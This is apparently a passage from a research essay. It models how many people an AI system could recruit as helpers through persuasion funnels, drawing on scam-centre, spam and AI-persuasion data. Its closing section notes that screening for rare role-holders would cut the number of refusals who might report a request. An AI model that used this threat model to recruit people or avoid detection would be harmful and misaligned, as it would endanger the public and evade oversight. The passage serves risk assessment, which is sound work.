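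| Rate varied | Range | Expected helpers | High result divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.1% to 5% | 1.4 to 70 | 50 |
| Compliance | 1% to 20% | 2 to 40 | 20 |
| Engagement | 2% to 30% | 2.8 to 42 | 15 |
| Carry-through | 5% to 50% | 3.5 to 35 | 10 |

Capability comes first, and the 5% limit probably understates its effect. A task that half of people can do has 500,000 times as many helpers as one that needs a one-in-a-million role. But most of that variation is between tasks, so much of the uncertainty about capability disappears once someone names the task, because they can often look up how many people hold a licence or live in a city.

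The compliance rate is harder to estimate. The 1% to 20% range suits requests that seem fairly ordinary. If the rate for a plainly dangerous request could be as low as one in a million, the range would span a factor of 200,000, and uncertainty about the other rates would hardly matter. Sandberg and colleagues found the same imbalance among their factors. They put the scientific uncertainty at about one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) for the rate at which stars form, about eight for how long a civilisation lasts, and 200 for the chance that life begins on a suitable planet. Better data on carry-through would do little to narrow the final estimate here, just as better data on stars would have done almost nothing to narrow theirs.

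The table fixes the number of first replies at a million, although that number may vary more than any of the rates. Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that successful digital content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, whereas very persuasive messages are rarely that much more persuasive than average ones. He is writing about messages such as adverts and propaganda, but the audiences of AI systems could vary just as widely, from the users of a small app to those of the most popular chatbot.

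Two experiments with 14,779 British adults fit his argument. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to people about real petitions and then counted how many signed. The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies. The weakest raised the share who signed by 16.2 percentage points and the strongest by 23.7, less than 1.5 times as much. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to this kind of persuasion may be getting people to join the conversation at all.

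### Checking the method on a known total

A proper test of the method would apply the rates from one funnel to the starting count of another and compare the prediction with the actual result. The leaked call-centre files are unsuitable for this because Qurium gives the number of payers but not of registrants. Dividing the larger network's 27,000 payers by 7% gives about 386,000 registrants, but that calculation assumes the rate being tested.

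The Storm spam campaigns are better because researchers counted people at both ends of the funnel. The rates from the first postcard campaign, which asked people to run a free program, can be used to predict the results of the other two. One repeated the postcard request around April 1, and the other tried to sell drugs from an online pharmacy.

| Campaign predicted | Starting count | Predicted | Actual |
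|---|---|---|---|
| April postcards | 40.1 million emails | 152 | 225 |
| April postcards | 2,721 site visits | 225 | 225 |
| Pharmacy | 347.6 million emails | 1,313 | 28 |
| Pharmacy | 10,522 site visits | 869 | 28 |

When the request stayed the same, the prediction based on site visits, the nearest equivalent to a first reply, was exactly right. The prediction based on the number of emails was about a third too low, because a larger share of people clicked in April. The exact match was partly luck, since chance alone could easily have changed the total by 15, but it still supports starting the count at the reply.

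When the request changed to a purchase, the prediction based on site visits was 31 times too high. The senders, the method of contact and the season were all nearly the same, so even a rate from a closely related campaign can be badly wrong.

A smaller change can also make a prediction wrong. Chen and colleagues placed adverts on Meta's platforms that offered no payment. These reached 14,523 accounts and led to 650 clicks and 55 conversations in which the person wrote something. The obvious difference in their next advert was that it offered people a dollar. At the earlier rate, it would have led to about 31 such conversations among the 8,253 people who saw it, but it led to 102.

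These tests suggest that an estimate might be right to within a factor of two when the rates come from the same request, and wrong by a factor of 30 or more when they don't. The tests covered short funnels that required no rare skills. No comparable record exists for a long task, so the 20% carry-through rate is even less tested.

### When the request isn't for money

The 7% rate applies to payments, but an AI system might want many things that don't involve paying. Replacing it with other rates shows how much the result depends on the action requested. The last two columns keep the 10% engagement and 20% carry-through rates.

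| Request | Compliance rate | Helpers before capability | With a one-in-1,000 skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install a harmless app for an AI chat partner (Gressel and colleagues) | 46% | 9,200 | 9.2 |
| Sign a petition (Hackenburg and colleagues) | At least 19.7% | At least 3,940 | At least 3.9 |
| Make a first deposit (Qurium) | 7% | 1,400 | 1.4 |
| Donate to a cause joined on Facebook (Lewis and colleagues) | 0.24% | 48 | 0.05 |
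| A dangerous request (illustrative) | 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 0.002 |
| A very dangerous request (illustrative) | 1 in a million | 0.02 | 0.00002 |

The 46% from Gressel and colleagues covers only the 22 people who had already chatted for a week. The petition figure of 19.7 percentage points is a minimum because it is the difference in signing rates between people who talked to the AI about the petition and a control group that discussed something else, and some of the control group may also have signed. Only people who completed every step of signing were counted, so also applying a 20% carry-through rate makes the estimate for petitions too low.

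The petition experiments also made several requests of the same people, which removes the problem of comparing different groups. In the first experiment, the effect of an AI conversation differed considerably between requests. It raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points, and donations by 4.9% of the bonus money that people could give away. Participants could also spend a few minutes on a dull task, raising 3p for the organisation with each click of a button, up to 100 times. The conversation added an average of only 2.3 clicks, and this effect was no longer statistically significant when one petition was excluded.

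How much an AI changed people's opinions was a poor predictor of how much it changed their behaviour. Across the 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type in the first experiment, the ones that changed opinions most were no better at producing signatures, and the same was true of the eight strategies in the second. The number of people an AI convinces therefore can't simply be used as an estimate of how many will comply.

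The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the petition. If that holds for other requests, an AI system would do best with requests that many people already support, and badly with requests that nobody already supports. This is somewhat reassuring about requests that nearly everyone finds repugnant, but less so about requests that a small minority would welcome, because the argument from rare compliance depends on only a few willing people.

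All of these participants were paid, and signing a petition takes very little effort. The bottom two rows of the table therefore remain guesses, and the answer for the most worrying tasks depends on them. At a rate of one in 10,000, a sender with 714 million first replies would expect about 1,400 helpers for a task that anyone can do, but only 1.4 for a task that needs a skill found in one person in 1,000.

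### When screening comes first

The calculation above assumes that the sender talks to everyone and considers capability last, whereas a real sender might start with capability. The order doesn't change the product as long as each rate is based on the people who reached that stage, but a rate taken from another source may already reflect screening.

Suppose a call centre has 1,000 registrants, drops the 500 with no money and persuades 70 of the rest to pay, for an overall rate of 7%. Someone who multiplies 1,000 by 7% and then by the 50% who have money will predict 35 payers, half the true number, because the 7% already accounts for the people with no money. Qurium reports that agents ask about salary and occupation before the first deposit, which suggests that the real 7% also reflects some screening for money.

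Screening also began before anyone registered. The larger network paid its marketers more for victims from countries where it expected people to have more money. In one spreadsheet that Qurium describes, the marketer got $1,350 for a Canadian depositor and $1,250 for a Spanish one. The registrants were therefore probably better off than a random sample of internet users.

The rates would change again if conversations took less labor. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that workers in scam compounds used ChatGPT daily, and some compounds were testing ways for one worker to manage several victims at once. A sender with more capacity can keep talking to poor prospects that a human team would drop. The share who comply would then fall, because more reluctant people would be counted, but the number who comply could rise.

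Screening makes the biggest difference for the one-in-a-million role. Without it, the sender needs 714 million first replies to expect one helper. About 66 million people would hear the request and refuse, and any of them could report it. A sender who could identify the role's holders and talk only to them would need 714 first replies and face about 66 refusals.

If one internet user in a million holds the role, there are only about 6,300 holders in the world. At these rates, it would take 714 replies to get one helper on average, so 11% of all holders would have to reply.
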